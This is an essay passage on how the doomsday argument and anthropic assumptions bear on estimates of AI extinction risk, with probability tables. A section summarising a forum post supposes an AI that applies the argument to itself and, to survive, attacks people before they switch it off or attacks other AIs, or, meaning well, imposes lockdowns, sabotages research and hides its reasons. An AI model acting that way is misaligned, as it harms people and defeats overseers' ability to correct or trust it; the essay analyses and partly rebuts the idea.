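The doomsday argument changes estimates of the risk from AI differently depending on whether AIs belong in our reference class. Suppose the Metaculus figure refers to complete extinction, and that a long human future would contain 1,000 times as many people as one that ends early. Suppose also that an AI that killed everybody would then make enough copies of itself to match the number of minds in the long human future.

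| Method | AI kills everyone | Something else kills everyone | Humanity lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without birth ranks | 3 per cent | 2 per cent | 95 per cent |
| SSA, counting only humans | 59 per cent | 39 per cent | 2 per cent |
| SSA, counting humans and AIs | 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |
| SIA, either way | 3 per cent | 2 per cent | 95 per cent |

If the reference class includes only humans, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives extinction from AI and extinction from other causes 1,000 times as much weight. AI remains one and a half times as likely to kill us as everything else together, so the argument doesn't help decide which danger to work on. If the class also includes AIs, a takeover followed by trillions of machine minds becomes a kind of Doom Late. The argument then makes such a takeover very improbable and raises the probability of a pandemic or nuclear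 war that leaves no minds at all. Someone can therefore use the doomsday argument as evidence that AI will kill us only by leaving AIs out of the reference class or expecting the AI population to die out or stay small.

If digital minds are left out of the count, Hanson's point applies again that a low human total need not mean extinction, since people might turn into digital minds. People might also live much longer. If AI helped 10 billion people live for 10,000 years each, there would be only a million births a year, and the next 100 billion births would take 100,000 years.

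The last row of the table does not depend on the choice. Crisford's *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* explains why. Suppose Bob counts twice as many observers as you do under some hypothesis, perhaps because he includes AIs. SIA leads him to double the weight of that hypothesis, but SSA leads him to halve it, because he is half as likely to be the particular observer he is, so he ends up agreeing with you.

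*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) takes a different approach to the choice of class, allowing a person to carry out one doomsday analysis for *Homo sapiens* and another, overlapping one for the whole genus *Homo*. In the same way, she could estimate the number of humans and, separately, the number of humans and AIs combined. These estimates need not contradict each other, because they are of different totals, but only the first is about human extinction.

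A third possibility is to count only people who think about such questions. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* suggests that people wonder why they live so early mainly in the period soon after the invention of science, before they know enough to stop wondering. Such people would live early however long humanity lasted, so they can't infer anything about extinction from their position. In a short LessWrong post, parrhesia proposed that even if few more people will reason about their place among observers, the cause might be a superintelligence that answers the question for everybody.

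### An AI that applied the argument to itself

*Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what an advanced AI might conclude from its place in the order of observers. Gott's 95 per cent limit puts the total number of observers at no more than 20 times the number so far. At 150 million births a year, that leaves humans up to about 12,700 years. If the number of AIs that have ever existed doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. An AI that counted only AIs would therefore expect their history to end very soon, with an even chance that it ends during each doubling.

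A person can exclude future machines from her reference class because they are so unlike her. An AI would find it harder to exclude AIs slightly better than itself, and would have to keep excluding them as they improved.

The post describes two ways such a belief could be dangerous. An AI that wanted to survive might conclude that people were about to switch it off, and attack them first. It might also attack other AIs because they use up the remaining total. A well-meaning AI that counted humans and AIs together might expect human extinction within a few years. To prevent this, it might impose lockdowns or sabotage research, and hide its reasons from people who would not accept them.

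Being early is evidence about how many AIs will exist, but it does not set a fixed total for them to use up. Destroying the others would not make the survivor any safer from whatever would otherwise have ended its existence, unless they were the danger. An AI could still mistakenly believe there is a total to use up, so the worry does not depend on the argument being correct.

The post estimates the extra risk of catastrophe by multiplying eight guesses:

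0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1 per cent

In the post's estimate, 0.1 is the probability that the argument is valid for AIs, and the 0.5 after it is the probability that counting AIs is the correct way to use it. But the danger depends on whether an AI believes the argument, not on whether the argument is correct. If an AI were equally likely to accept it either way, those two factors would drop out and the result would be about 2 per cent, 20 times higher. The post calls its figure illustrative and possibly wrong by orders of magnitude.

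An AI that accepted SIA would not fear an early end, but the post suggests it might become almost certain that microbes are conscious, because there would then be vastly more observers. It might then neglect people in favour of microbes. Crisford's explanation shows that this reasoning leaves out a step. SIA raises the weight of the hypothesis that microbes are conscious in proportion to the number of microbes, but the AI also knows that it is not a microbe, and updating on that lowers the weight by the same factor.

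### An early end or a simulation

If humanity has a long future, living just before advanced AI arrives is unusual. It would be less unusual if the future were short, or if it were long and people ran many simulations of this period. To compare these two explanations, suppose that 10 billion people live through the period before advanced AI and that the simulation explanation has a prior probability of only 1 per cent.

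| Future | Prior | Share of people who seem to live just before advanced AI | Probability after using this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion people in total | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 200 trillion people, no simulations | 94 per cent | 0.005 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 200 trillion people, and 1,000 simulations of our period | 1 per cent | 4.8 per cent | 16 per cent |

Under SSA, with everybody in the reference class, the evidence counts strongly against a long future without simulations. It hardly distinguishes an early end from a simulation, since our position is almost equally common in both cases. A person's choice between them depends mainly on her prior beliefs and on how many simulations she expects people to run. According to the forum post, an AI has more reason than a person to suspect a simulation, since it is already software and is probably easier to simulate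 than a human brain.

### What surviving so far tells us about AI

When Tyler remarked in 2009 that the world had repeatedly failed to end, another reader objected that finding ourselves in a world that has not ended is no evidence. Tyler replied that he meant how long it had lasted. Thomas's later criticism of the anthropic shadow supports Tyler, because long survival is less probable in a more dangerous world. But another reader of the 2009 discussion pointed out that the world could now plausibly end in ways that had not existed before.

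In an example from the discussion of *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, you wake up in a room and read that your chance of being killed in your sleep was either 1 in 100 or 99 in 100. If you thought these equally likely beforehand, you should now be 99 per cent sure that it was 1 in 100. Similarly, our survival of the Cuban Missile Crisis and several false alarms is some evidence that the chance of nuclear war on those occasions was lower than people feared. Our survival tells us little about the risk from AI, since no superintelligent machine existed at the time.

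The absence of visible alien civilisations is also a poor guide to the danger of AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats it as evidence that machines do not take over planets and expand, but a reader replied that we also see no sign of civilisations that survived their machines. Another commenter pointed out that we have observed no species going through the development of advanced AI. People could learn from their own survival how dangerous it is only after building it.
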